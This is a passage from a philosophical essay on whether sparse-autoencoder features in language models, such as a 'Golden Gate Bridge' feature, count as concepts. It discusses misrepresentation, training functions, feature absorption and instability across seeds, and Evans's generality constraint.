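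Another feature from the same work comes closer to showing misrepresentation. The "code error" feature fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, on similar bugs in two other programming languages and on division by zero. It did not fire on spelling mistakes in English prose, so it was not simply responding to typos. When Templeton and colleagues gave the model code without bugs and held the feature at a high value, the model produced an error message. When they gave it code with a bug and held the feature at a strongly negative value, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug.

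These experiments resemble the reverse of Millière and Buckner's correction, since they make an internal state wrong and get the matching wrong answer. The effects are also much more fitting than a chatbot's claim to be a bridge, because we would expect an error message from a system that had wrongly registered a bug. But the interventions were still extreme. The SAE's activation formula replaces negative numbers with zero, so the feature never takes a negative value without intervention.

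Evidence for a third feature comes from activations at their ordinary strength. The "addition" feature fires on the names of functions that add numbers, even when a function adds only by calling another one. Templeton and colleagues estimated how much each feature contributed to the model's output on code that used such a function, and this feature was among the top ten. When they held it active on code without any addition, the model behaved as if it had to add. Together, these results support the claim that the model uses the feature in its normal work. The same kind of evidence is needed for the bridge feature.

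### What training selects for

If function determines what a feature represents, it matters what the model's training rewarded. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that the parts of a system get their functions from the function of the whole. A model like GPT-3, trained to predict the next token, has the function of producing likely text. Its internal states can therefore have the function of tracking words, grammar and the statistics of language, but not bridges.

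GPT-3 answered many trivia questions correctly, but this is compatible with Butlin's view. A model could say that Richard I was king of England before John because it represents who succeeded whom, or because it represents which sentences are common. Butlin prefers the second explanation, partly because we would expect a model of the second kind to repeat popular misconceptions too. People can use the model as a reference book, but Butlin thinks a use that did not shape the model cannot give its states new content.

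Williams gives an example that separates the two functions. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it, a model that still answered "Warsaw" would succeed if its task were to predict what people write, but fail if its task were to name the capital.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that language models can have internal states about the world beyond text. They say these states must have suitable causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information. In a Brains Blog post about the paper, they say that text can provide the causal relations because people who live in the world write it. Most people know about quarks and ancient cities only through similarly indirect causal chains.

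They rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, for the history of selection. Developers reward answers partly for accuracy, which depends on how the world is. Internal states that help the model give true answers tend to survive this training because of the information they carry.

They suggest more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough, particularly in closed domains such as board games. The usual example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained on records of Othello moves. Researchers could read the state of the board from its activations, and when they changed the activations for one square, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Later work suggests that the model relies on many local and sometimes conflicting rules, so it may not have a single coherent picture of the board. Either way, earlier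 moves fully determine which moves are legal in Othello, whereas people can write almost anything about a bridge.

Adding images to a network's training data does not answer Butlin's argument, which is about what the training rewards. In the first version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) imagine an implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do. A network that learned to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would have extremely rich data. But it would still be predicting recordings, just as a language model predicts text, and it would have no more direct contact with the people's surroundings than a language model does.

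Fine-tuning changes the rewards, but much of it relies on people to rate the model's answers, and raters reward what they believe. If they all thought the bridge was in Los Angeles, fine-tuning would favour that answer. Williams still thinks ratings change the model's task, because the raters' judgements about what an answer means and whether it is true help cause the model's later behaviour. Ratings seem to select for truth to the extent that raters can recognise it.

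Current training further weakens Butlin's premise that training rewards only likely text. Leading models now also learn by reinforcement on tasks whose results can be checked without relying on a rater's opinion, such as writing programs that pass tests or solving mathematical problems. The premise is false of these models, though Butlin's conclusion may still hold for GPT-3. Millière and Buckner regard it as a fallacy to infer from a model's first stage of training that all it does is predict tokens. Butlin's own reasoning implies that a medical chatbot whose function was to diagnose patients could represent rashes and not just the word "rash".

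Reinforcement on one kind of task does not give every feature a function in the world, though. Rewards for working programs favour states that track what programs do, so they could give a "code error" feature the function of indicating real bugs. But they give little reason to think that a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature has the function of indicating a bridge. It would have that function only if training preserved it because it helped the model answer questions about San Francisco accurately, or do tasks such as planning a route across the bay. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to robots as a clearer case, because some recent models learn from images, language and movements together, and training preserves states that help them act successfully.

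Templeton and colleagues studied the fine-tuned version of Claude 3 Sonnet, so its bridge feature could have acquired a function concerning the bridge. Even if the feature formed earlier, while the model was learning to predict text, it could have acquired that function later if fine-tuning preserved it because it helped the model give true answers. To find out, researchers would have to follow the feature through training and test whether it contributed to rewarded answers.

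Some interpretability research does not use this history. Harding lets the researcher choose the task and then asks whether an activation helps or harms performance on it. This suits an engineer who wants to know why a model gives tourists wrong directions to the bridge, whatever the model's training rewarded. But correctness then depends on the researcher's interests. An activation that counts as an error for a researcher who wants true answers could count as a success for one who wants the model to imitate a confused tourist.

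### Structure that the network exploits

Williams considers another way internal states can represent the world, through the relations between them. On a map, the distances between dots correspond to the distances between cities. Activations can have a similar structure. For example, Templeton and colleagues found that features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco, lay near the bridge feature, while features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite lay farther away.

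Such correspondences are so easy to find that their existence proves little. The distances between a frog's patterns of brain activity might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this would not help the frog catch prey. Williams therefore counts a correspondence only if the system exploits it, which means that the system's processing is sensitive to the relations between its internal states and its success depends on how well those relations match the world.

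Transformers can at least meet the sensitivity requirement. Fintan Mallory, in another post on the Brains Blog, points out that their attention heads, which move information between tokens, compute dot products between vectors, so the relations between vectors can affect later processing. Williams also discusses an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on questions about capital cities. They found that a model got from "Poland" to "Warsaw" partly by adding a particular vector to its activations. Adding the same vector when the model was about to say "China" pushed it towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so adding this vector is at most part of how the model finds capitals.

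It is harder to show that success depends on a match with the world, because the structure of language often resembles the structure of what people talk about. A model might place "Paris" in the same relation to "France" as "Warsaw" to "Poland" because those are the capitals, or because the words occur together in similar ways. Williams proposes using cases where the facts and the word statistics differ. For instance, people may well mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra. Researchers could adjust the model's activations to fit the real capitals more closely, then adjust them to fit the word statistics, and compare how much each change improved performance.

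This test could give a result that Butlin would not expect. A model whose only task is to predict text might first compute the real capital and then adjust for what people tend to write. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, for example, it might start with the right answer and change it. The function of the whole system therefore does not determine what its parts represent.

The nearest existing experiment is by Chen and colleagues, who used probes to find directions corresponding to latitude and longitude in two language models. Pushing a city's activations away from its true coordinates made the models much worse at naming its country, while pushing them towards the true coordinates helped only a little. Williams argues that, because the models were trained only to predict text, the researchers should have measured how likely the answers were rather than whether they were true. Williams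 also objects that the researchers did not compare the geographical structure with the structure of word statistics, which might have explained the models' success equally well.

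## Whether features belong to the network or to the method that finds them

Anyone who claims that a feature is the concept BRIDGE first has to say which feature. Suppose one SAE has a single "Golden Gate Bridge" unit, and a larger SAE trained on the same layer has one unit for the bridge as a landmark and another for it as a traffic route. The network is the same, so it's unclear which of these units, if any, is the network's concept.

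Many interpretability researchers hoped that large enough dictionaries would settle such questions. Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, calls the assumption behind this hope the strong feature hypothesis. It holds that a network's whole computation consists of interactions among directions, each with a simple meaning of its own. Smith accepts that many properties have directions but doubts the rest of the hypothesis. It isn't clear what makes a meaning simple, since DOG could be basic or a compound of all the breeds. A network may also need variables that mean nothing outside a computation, like a program's counter for how many times it has repeated a step. A bigger dictionary isn't always better either, since one with an entry for every training example would reconstruct those examples perfectly without explaining anything.

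### Splitting and absorption

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, several narrower features often replace one broad feature, which is called feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE with one unit for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lower-case l. Splitting like this is fairly harmless because the narrow units together still cover all the cases.

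Feature absorption is worse. The broad unit remains, but it stops firing on some of its instances because a more specific unit fires on them instead. Suppose a network has a direction a for animals and a perpendicular direction d for whatever distinguishes dogs from other animals, both of length 1. For simplicity, let a passage about a dog have the activation vector a + d, and a passage about any other animal the vector a.

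An SAE could learn the obvious pair of units: an "animal" unit that reads and writes a, and a "dog" unit that reads and writes d. On a dog passage, both units are active at strength 1, and together they reconstruct a + d.

But there is another solution. The "dog" unit still reads d, but writes a + d. The "animal" unit still writes a, but reads along a − d. On a cat passage its reading is (a − d) · a = 1, as before. On a dog passage its reading is

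(a − d) · (a + d) = 1 − 1 = 0

so it stays silent, and the "dog" unit writes the whole of a + d by itself. The reconstruction is perfect either way.

The sparsity penalty favours the absorbing pair. Suppose that out of 1,000 passages, 50 are about dogs and 150 are about other animals. If the penalty is the sum of activation strengths, it is 150 + (2 × 50) = 250 for the obvious pair and 150 + 50 = 200 for the absorbing pair. Templeton and colleagues' penalty also counts the length of the written direction (√2, or about 1.41, for a + d), which raises the absorbing pair's total to about 221, still below 250. Training therefore pushes the SAE towards an "animal" unit that fires on cats and horses but never on dogs. Anyone who labelled this unit from its strongest activations would probably still call it "animal".

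Chanin and colleagues proved that, in an idealised case, the penalty falls steadily as absorption increases, provided the narrower feature never occurs without the broader one. They also trained a tiny SAE on four artificial features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only alongside another. A weaker form appeared even when the narrower feature occurred without the broader one 5% of the time.

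They looked for absorption in a real model using the first letters of words, because the right answers are known. They trained linear probes to identify a word's first letter from the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and compared the probes with the best-matching units in publicly available SAEs. One SAE had a good "starts with S" unit, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines a classifier's false alarms and misses into one number, and a perfect score is 1.) The unit didn't fire on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly.

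A different unit, which fired on variants of "short", had taken over. Its output was only about a fifth as closely aligned with the probe's S direction, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Setting this unit to zero affected the model's choice of first letter far more than zeroing any other unit. When the researchers removed the S direction from the unit's output and repeated the test, the effect largely disappeared.

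They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. No SAE matched the probes. Their measure probably undercounts absorption because it misses cases where several units share the absorbed direction.

The model encoded the fact that "short" starts with S and used it, but the SAE's "starts with S" unit didn't fire. If we treated that unit as the model's concept, we would mistake the SAE's error for the model's. The same worry applies to any attempt to find misrepresentation by looking for a unit that should have fired and didn't.

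### One network, many dictionaries

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether SAEs find a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 units. Then they moved units from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and checked whether the reconstructions improved.

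Of the 1,536 units in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such units to the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstruction, so it had been missing information. Adding units that did have a close match usually made the reconstruction worse, because it then included the same information twice.

Some units in larger dictionaries resembled several units from smaller dictionaries, which suggests that they were combinations. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. Six units are enough to describe any coloured shape, but each shape needs two active units, such as "blue" and "square". With nine units, an SAE can give each combination its own unit and activate only one at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the nine-unit dictionary, even though the network has no separate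 "blue square" direction.

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 units. It broke a unit for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a unit's parts, another model picked the right unit out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the second SAE captured only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts leave out a lot. They also don't look much like the parts of a concept, since someone who thinks about Einstein in Chinese characters isn't missing part of the concept EINSTEIN just because there is no capital E.

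Even with the size fixed, the result depends on the random seed that sets an SAE's initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed. They counted a unit as shared if its reading and writing directions both closely matched those of a single unit in the other SAE. Two SAEs with about 131,000 units each, trained on part of Meta's Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their units. For a smaller model, Pythia 160M, two SAEs shared 42%, and across nine training runs about 35% of a typical SAE's units appeared in no other run. Some of these unshared units had clear labels, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

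The overlap depends on the type of SAE. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and the older penalty described in the first section, found that more than 90% of units were shared. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the most active units instead of using that penalty. They conclude that an SAE provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the model uses.

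Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that about 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the dictionaries were smaller and only the writing directions had to match. More importantly, silencing the stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than silencing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to word fragments, punctuation and other surface details, so a "bridge" feature would be more likely to be stable.

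Still, agreement between seeds shows only that a method gives consistent results. If the penalty favors an "animal" unit that does not activate on dogs, every run might produce one.

### Untrained networks and the giraffe

If features are things a network has learned, an untrained network shouldn't have any. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For 100 units from each SAE, a language model wrote a label and then used it to guess which tokens activated the unit. In many settings, especially with the larger models, guesses based on the labels were about as accurate for the random networks as for the trained ones.

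A random network still gives the word "bridge" the same starting vector every time. Traces of that vector remain after the random layers, so an SAE can learn a unit for the word. When Heap and colleagues instead gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, the labels did little better than chance.

The random networks' features stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every layer, while the trained networks' features covered a wider variety of tokens in later layers. Gerasimov and colleagues found that in a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although many features still had labels that scored well. A good label is therefore poor evidence that the network has learned anything, but the evidence is better if the feature also reappears across seeds and responds to many different wordings.

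Even in a trained network, an SAE could pick out categories that the network doesn't use. Lucius Bushnaq, another interpretability researcher, imagines a network that draws animals on request. The first half turns the request into fifty numbers for properties such as size, furriness and length of tail. The second half draws the animal from those numbers alone. An SAE trained on the second half might well find units for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might find "fat giraffe". But the second half doesn't use any of these categories to draw. If someone set the fifty numbers by hand to suit a unicorn, the network would draw a unicorn, even if its training data contained no unicorns.

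The "giraffe" unit would pass many of the tests described so far. It would fire whenever the network drew a giraffe, and adding its direction would make other drawings more giraffe-like, because the direction is a particular mixture of size, furriness and other attributes. A researcher would find the mistake only by changing furriness alone and seeing that the drawing changed in an orderly way that no one could predict from a list of animals.

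Language models may be less vulnerable to this problem because they do many different things. A dictionary that has to cover Latin grammar, computer code and newspaper opinion columns has few entries left for individual animals, so it might do better to learn features for size and furriness and reuse them across animals. Any one text involves only a few of these subjects, so features can be sparse across subjects even if the network combines them freely within each one. This is a good reason not to assume that every SAE feature is like "giraffe". But the argument depends on entries being scarce, and researchers keep making dictionaries larger.

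### Concepts that don't fit a single direction

The kind of SAE also affects which features researchers can find, so switching designs can reveal some concepts and hide others. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show in *Projecting Assumptions* that each design works best if the network arranges its concepts in a particular way. In the basic SAE, each unit is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. If three groups of texts lie along a line and only the texts in the middle group share a concept, no single unit can pick out that group, because no single flat boundary separates it from both ends. TopK SAEs can draw more flexible boundaries, but they use the same number of units for every input, which is a poor fit if some concepts need one dimension and others need several.

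Some concepts, such as days of the week, need more than one dimension. In some models the days lie roughly on a circle, with Sunday next to both Saturday and Monday. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found such curved shapes, which they call manifolds, in Llama 3.1 8B for days of the week, temperatures, colours, ages and years. These shapes affect the model's behaviour. When the researchers gradually moved the activations from the typical position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers shifted smoothly.

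An SAE could represent the circle of days with a small group of units that together span the plane it lies in, or it could give each stretch of the circle its own unit. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE and found a mixture of the two, in which many partly redundant units each covered a piece of the shape. Among the units for calendar years, some fired on every tenth year, tracking the last digit, and others carried information about the decade. None of these units is a good candidate for the concept YEAR, or even for the concept 1987.

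This could also explain why different seeds give different features, since there are many equally good ways to divide a circle into pieces. Gerasimov and colleagues tested a similar idea with artificial data, in which some features had their own directions and twenty others shared a two-dimensional plane. SAEs recovered the separate features almost perfectly on every run, but a feature in the shared plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable features likewise changed from run to run, while the subspaces they spanned stayed much the same. These results don't prove that all instability has this cause.

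### Replications and plain probes

These problems matter in practice if they make features unreliable. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt tested this in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* by trying to reproduce Templeton and colleagues' main results with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. They required features to meet something close to the information and use conditions. They could extract features and steer with them, but the effects depended heavily on the layer, steering strength and context. Features on similar themes were also hard to tell apart. Claude's features may behave better, since the replication used a different model. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that steering may be fragile because pushing along a single direction takes the activations off the curve they normally follow.

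If SAE units were the categories a network uses, one might expect a few of them to make excellent classifiers. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared classifiers built from SAE units with ordinary probes on a range of tasks chosen to be difficult. The SAE units performed poorly when the test data differed from the training data, and failed to represent complex concepts. Some early results seemed to favour SAEs, but this advantage disappeared in fairer comparisons. Newer designs have improved the results only slightly. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduced one that clearly beat other SAEs on a standard benchmark but only marginally on the 113 datasets from the 2025 comparison.

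This is weaker evidence against features than it may appear. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* acknowledges that even a network's true units might have only a mild advantage over probes. A probe is trained on exactly the property it has to detect, whether or not that property is one of the network's units. A probe for "giraffe", for example, would work very well on Bushnaq's network.

### From dependence on the method to a conclusion about concepts

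These findings suggest an argument that features are not concepts:

1. Which concepts a network has depends on the network, and not on how anyone examines it.
2. Which features an SAE finds depends on its size, its seed and its design.
3. So the features an SAE finds are not the network's concepts.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because two SAEs could each find some of a network's real features, along with some rubbish, just as two telescopes can show different real stars. It does follow that appearing in a dictionary isn't enough to make something one of the network's concepts. The stronger conclusion also requires that nothing about the network itself makes one dictionary better than another.

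One way to limit that addition is to build better dictionaries. *Tree SAE* (2026) learns features in a hierarchy, the structure that causes absorption in ordinary SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many runs, kept those that reappeared most often, and built a dictionary that reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one. A more radical approach is to avoid the second network. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model with built-in sparsity, which makes its own neurons easier to understand. Labels for 100 of its neurons predicted their activity with 87% accuracy, compared with 57% for a small ordinary model and 67% for an ordinary model of the same width, where chance was 50%. Such scores can mean little, as tests on random networks have shown. But these neurons are part of the model itself, so if an "animal" neuron did not respond to dogs, that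 would be a fact about the model.

Bhalla and colleagues think the basic unit should be a whole geometric object, such as the circle of days, instead of a single direction. Gerasimov and colleagues' reproducible subspaces support a similar view. The philosophical accounts of concepts don't require a concept's vehicle to be a straight line, so a curve could stand for YEAR and a point on it for 1987. But researchers still have to decide which features to group together, and that choice could bring back the same dependence on method. Bhalla and colleagues grouped units by how they fired together. This recovered the shapes for temperature and colour and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific writing, but they regard such grouping as an unreliable workaround.

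Daniel Dennett's view of patterns suggests a way to accept some of this dependence. For Dennett, a pattern is real if using it makes a description much shorter than a list of every detail and still gives good predictions. Several patterns can be real at once, so two different dictionaries can both describe real patterns. But the view doesn't make every dictionary equally good. Describing Bushnaq's network in terms of giraffes and elephants predicts its ordinary drawings but not the unicorn, while a description in terms of size and furriness predicts both. An "animal" unit that ignores dogs gives wrong predictions about dogs. Someone who holds this view can therefore say that a feature belongs to the network to the extent that it helps predict what the network does, including under new interventions.

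Defenders of features can also point out that people have concepts at several levels of detail. The same person can have the concepts ANIMAL, DOG and GREYHOUND, and we don't have to pick one as the real one. This is a good answer to splitting, since a network could have both a broad "bridge" feature and several narrower ones. But it doesn't answer absorption, because people who learn the concept DOG still think of dogs as animals.

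Two people may divide up colours differently because they have different minds, but two SAEs that differ only in their seed describe the same network. If only one of them has a unit for abbreviated country names, we can learn nothing from that difference about which concepts the network has.

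## What the generality constraint demands

Two SAEs can divide the same network into different features, but the network can do the same things whichever SAE researchers use. Gareth Evans's generality constraint is about what a thinker can do. Anyone who can think that a is F must be able to entertain the thought that a is G, for every property G they have a conception of. Clapp and Duhau, in *Varieties of the generality constraint*, point out that Evans meant the constraint to apply to subjects too. Someone who can think that John is happy and that Harry is sad must also be able to think that Harry is happy and John is sad.

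### Why thoughts should recombine

Evans starts from the observation that thinking of John as happy and thinking of Harry as happy share an element. He takes the common element to be an ability. Someone who has both thoughts uses one ability twice, and we call this ability having the concept HAPPY. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To think that John is happy, you need an ability to think about John and an ability to think of something as happy.
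2. Neither ability is tied to this one thought. You use the same ability when you think of Harry as happy, or of John as sad.
3. If you can think that Harry is sad, you also have the abilities to think about Harry and to think of something as sad.
4. So you already have the abilities you need to think that Harry is happy and that John is sad.

A critic could reject step 2 by suggesting that a creature might have one ability for thinking that John is happy and an unrelated one for thinking that Harry is happy. Evans's reply, as Lievers reconstructs it in *The Structure of Thoughts*, is that understanding a thought requires knowing what it would be for the thought to be true. That knowledge comes from knowing which object the thought is about and knowing what it is for something to have the property. The second piece of knowledge is not specific to John.

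Evans set a high standard for the first piece, requiring the thinker to grasp what fundamentally distinguishes the object from every other object. Christopher Peacocke thought this relied on a questionable theory of identity and proposed a simpler account. On his account, to have the concept HAPPY is to know what it is for an arbitrary thing to be happy, so anyone who has HAPPY and can think about Harry knows what it would be for Harry to be happy. Lievers objects that this is too abstract because it does not explain how anyone acquires such knowledge, which in the most basic cases seems to come from perceiving things.

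Sainsbury (2025), in *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names*, notes a tension between Evans's high standard for thinking about an object and his view that it is easy to learn to use a proper name. If Evans is right about both, a language model could use the sentence "Harry is sad" correctly without thinking about Harry.

A thinker who has both abilities must also be able to put them together. Grzankowski (2022), in *Generalized generality and non-propositional attitudes*, therefore adds a general ability to combine concepts, and argues that sentence-like representations in the head would not guarantee generality by themselves.

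Some useful representations lack this generality. To locate a sound, the brain must in some sense represent the speed of sound and the distance between the ears. Evans observed that nobody would expect this part of the brain to represent the speed of light, or the distance between any other things. Grzankowski also cites Martin Davies's example of a creature that has a detector for hawks diving on beetles but none for beetles diving on hawks. The detector's label includes HAWK and BEETLE, but the creature may have neither concept. A neural network feature labelled "hawk diving on a beetle" would raise the same doubt.

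### Photographs and abacuses

Evans's shared ability is different from shared subject matter, and Elisabeth Camp uses two photographs to show the difference. A photograph of John smiling and a photograph of Harry smiling have a subject in common, since both show a happy man. But no part of the first photograph appears in the second, and nothing that produced the first need have helped to produce the second. Similarly, two activation vectors might both carry the information that somebody is happy without the network having used one ability to produce them, so a probe that detects "happy" in both doesn't establish a shared ability.

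Camp's other example is an abacus, whose parts recombine perfectly. Each bead contributes to the number in the same way wherever the other beads are, and anyone who can set the abacus to 27 and 45 can set it to 25 and 47. But the abacus has no concepts of numbers, partly because it needs someone to move its beads. *Talking our way to systematicity* (Salje 2018) makes a related point about timelines and Venn diagrams, whose parts users can rearrange freely within the rules. So recombination may be necessary for having concepts, but it isn't sufficient.

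How much more one requires depends on what one uses the word "concept" for. In *Systematicity and Conceptual Pluralism*, Martínez-Manrique describes the two extremes that Camp identifies. Minimalists count any representational ability as conceptual if it recombines systematically, even if the creature forms combinations only when its surroundings trigger them. Intellectualists also require language, or something that only language makes possible, such as reflecting on one's own thoughts. Camp's own requirement, spontaneous recombination, falls in between.

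In Camp's view, only creatures at the intellectualist end of the spectrum come close to full generality. A chimpanzee never has a use for most of the combinations open to it, whereas people can find a use for almost any because they have curiosity and imagination. Language models are hard to place on this spectrum. They produce outlandish combinations more readily than any chimpanzee, which puts them near the intellectualist end, but the abacus example shows that recombining easily is not enough to meet the requirement.

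### All combinations or some

Evans conceded that generality might be "an ideal, to which our actual system of thoughts only approximately conforms", so it is unclear how many combinations of concepts a thinker can be unable to think while still having those concepts.

In *Invertebrate Minds*, Carruthers defends a much weaker constraint. If a creature can think that a is F, it must be able to think that b is F for some other b, and that a is G for some other G. Otherwise, he argues, we would have no grounds to believe that the creature's thoughts have parts, or that those parts affect what the thoughts do. This argument does not support the demand that every part combine with every other.

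Evans's version requires far more than Carruthers's. Suppose a thinker has ten subjects and ten predicates, which make 100 possible thoughts. Evans's version requires all 100. Carruthers's version would allow five separate clusters, each with two subjects and two predicates that combine only with each other. Each cluster yields four thoughts, for a total of 20, and the thinker might be unable to form the other 80. A compromise would require some reasonable range of combinations, but it would need a standard for what counts as reasonable.

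Honeybees are the standard test case. A bee may be able to represent that there is nectar 200 metres north of the hive, and that the brood chamber is above it, but not that there is nectar 200 metres north of the brood chamber. It navigates by the sun outdoors and by gravity and smell in the dark of the hive, and may be unable to combine the two kinds of information. If so, bees would fail Evans's version of the constraint but could still pass the weaker one. *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)* (Carruthers 2009) argues that every well-motivated version of the constraint supports the claim that invertebrates have concepts. *Do honeybees have concepts?* (Aguilera Dreyse 2011) replies that honeybees do not satisfy the constraint.

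Carruthers explains full generality in people by our capacity to suppose things. A child who pretends that a banana is a telephone has joined two concepts that nothing in her experience had joined. But supposing is useful only to a creature that can already form beliefs and make plans, so he concludes that thought came before full generality. This is a good argument that bees could have minds of some kind. It may not show that they have concepts, since a follower of Evans could say that creatures which cannot suppose anything have non-conceptual beliefs.

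Clapp and Duhau defend the bee in a different way. The constraint only covers combinations that are grammatical in the thinker's system of representation. If the bee has one system for outdoors and another for the hive, then a mixed thought belongs to neither system, and the bee's inability to think it doesn't violate the constraint. But this defence could excuse any gap in a creature's thinking, because one could keep dividing its representations into smaller systems until each passed. Anyone who tests a neural network would therefore have to decide beforehand which of its representations belong to the same system, for reasons independent of the results.

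### Julius Caesar is a prime number

Evans restricted the generality constraint to predicates of an appropriate category for the subject. Someone who can think that Julius Caesar is a general and that seven is a prime number therefore doesn't have to be able to think that Julius Caesar is a prime number, which is nonsensical.

Camp rejects such restrictions, and Grzankowski also sees no reason to bar the thought that Caesar is a prime number. Someone who supposes it can infer that a prime number crossed the Rubicon, and someone who denies it can explain that generals are not numbers. Both the inference and the explanation seem to require understanding the sentence. Other combinations are harder to interpret. Clapp and Duhau contrast "Obama passed the health care bill" with "The health care bill passed Obama". The second is grammatical, but out of context it is hard to say what would make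 it true.

A researcher who excludes nonsensical combinations needs a criterion for nonsense that does not depend on what the model can handle. Otherwise, the researcher could dismiss any combination the model fails on as nonsense.

### Entertaining a thought

The generality constraint concerns which thoughts a thinker can entertain, not which ones it believes or knows to be true. You can entertain the thought that the Golden Gate Bridge is in Lisbon without believing it, and the thought that the bridge has an even number of rivets without any idea whether it does. Likewise, a model that can't say who designed a bridge may lack that knowledge and still be able to think that a given person designed it.

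It is harder to say what entertaining does require. Salje distinguishes weak understanding, which takes only knowing what the words mean and being able to rearrange them grammatically, from strong understanding, which also takes grasping how the parts contribute to what would make the whole sentence true. She borrows an example from Zoltán Szabó, who asks whether everyone who understands "within an hour" and "without a watch" also understands "within a watch". They all understand it in the weak sense, but perhaps nobody understands it in the strong sense.

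Clapp and Duhau argue that Jerry Fodor's case for compositional thought depends on this ambiguity. If grasping a thought takes only a command of grammar, human thought is obviously systematic, but that systematicity implies nothing about how the parts of a thought determine what would make it true. It is easy to make the same mistaken inference about language models, because their command of grammar is beyond dispute.

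Peacocke also allows that a person may be unable to form a particular thought because of brain damage, or because the thought is too painful, without lacking the concepts. The bee, by contrast, is working normally. A chatbot can face an obstacle too, since its developers may have trained it to refuse to write that a named person is a murderer, though it writes about that person and about murderers elsewhere. But not every failure should be attributed to an obstacle. If refusal training is the cause, a version of the model without that training should be able to write the sentence.

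### Abilities or parts

Evans's constraint describes abilities, not how a thinker comes to have them. One explanation would be a compositional medium, in which complex representations get their content from their parts and arrangement. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn thought this was the only good explanation. But a system can have systematic abilities or a compositional medium without having both. For example, a machine could store each of the 100 thoughts from the earlier example as a separate item with no parts. It could produce every combination, and a test of its answers would show perfect generality. Evans would still deny that it had concepts, because it would use nothing in common to produce "John is happy" and "Harry is happy."

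Martínez-Manrique goes further and suggests reading the constraint as a rule for attributing beliefs. On this reading, we may credit a creature with the beliefs that a is F and that b is G only if it could also make sense to credit it with the beliefs that a is G and that b is F. For example, jays remember where they have stored food, and it is useful to say that a jay believes there is food in a certain place. The jay might represent food and the place without ever joining them into one structured representation of that belief. A search inside the jay for a compound of FOOD and a location would then find nothing, but the attribution would still be a good one. Daniel Weiskopf reads the constraint more strictly, as a requirement on the creature's internal architecture.

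### Tests for models and features

Each reading leads to a different test, and a failure means something different in each.

| Reading | The model passes if | A failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Full recombination | it can combine every subject it can think about with every suitable predicate | that it falls short of an ideal that people may also miss |
| Partial recombination | it can vary both the subject and the predicate of each thought in some way | that the thought has no separate parts, and so contains no concepts |
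| Nonsense included | it can reason from the supposition that Julius Caesar is a prime number | very little, if Evans's restriction is right |
| Strong understanding | it can work out what would be the case if a new combination were true | that it can arrange the words without grasping the thought |
| Compositional medium | its internal state for a new combination contains reusable parts | that its abilities, if systematic, have some other basis |

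In these tests, researchers should not ask the model to recall facts. It would be better to ask it to suppose that the Golden Gate Bridge stood in Lisbon and say which river it would probably cross. A model that answers "the Tagus" has evidently processed the combination, whatever it has learned about the bridge's real location. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, since the model might not have learned that Lisbon is on the Tagus. Researchers could attribute the failure to the combination itself only after checking that the model has learned this fact and can handle the same bridge and the same city in other sentences.

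A direction in activation space does not entertain thoughts, so a single feature can't pass or fail any of the tests on behaviour. But it could be the basis of one of Evans's shared abilities, and researchers can test whether it is. If a "happy" feature underlies the model's ability to think of things as happy, disabling it should impair the model's handling of happiness in John, in Harry and in people it has never read about, without affecting its handling of sadness. If only sentences about John are affected, the feature is more like the hawk-and-beetle detector. If nothing is affected, the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. If the feature is an SAE unit that doesn't activate for Harry, the cause could be absorption, and the model may still have the concept.

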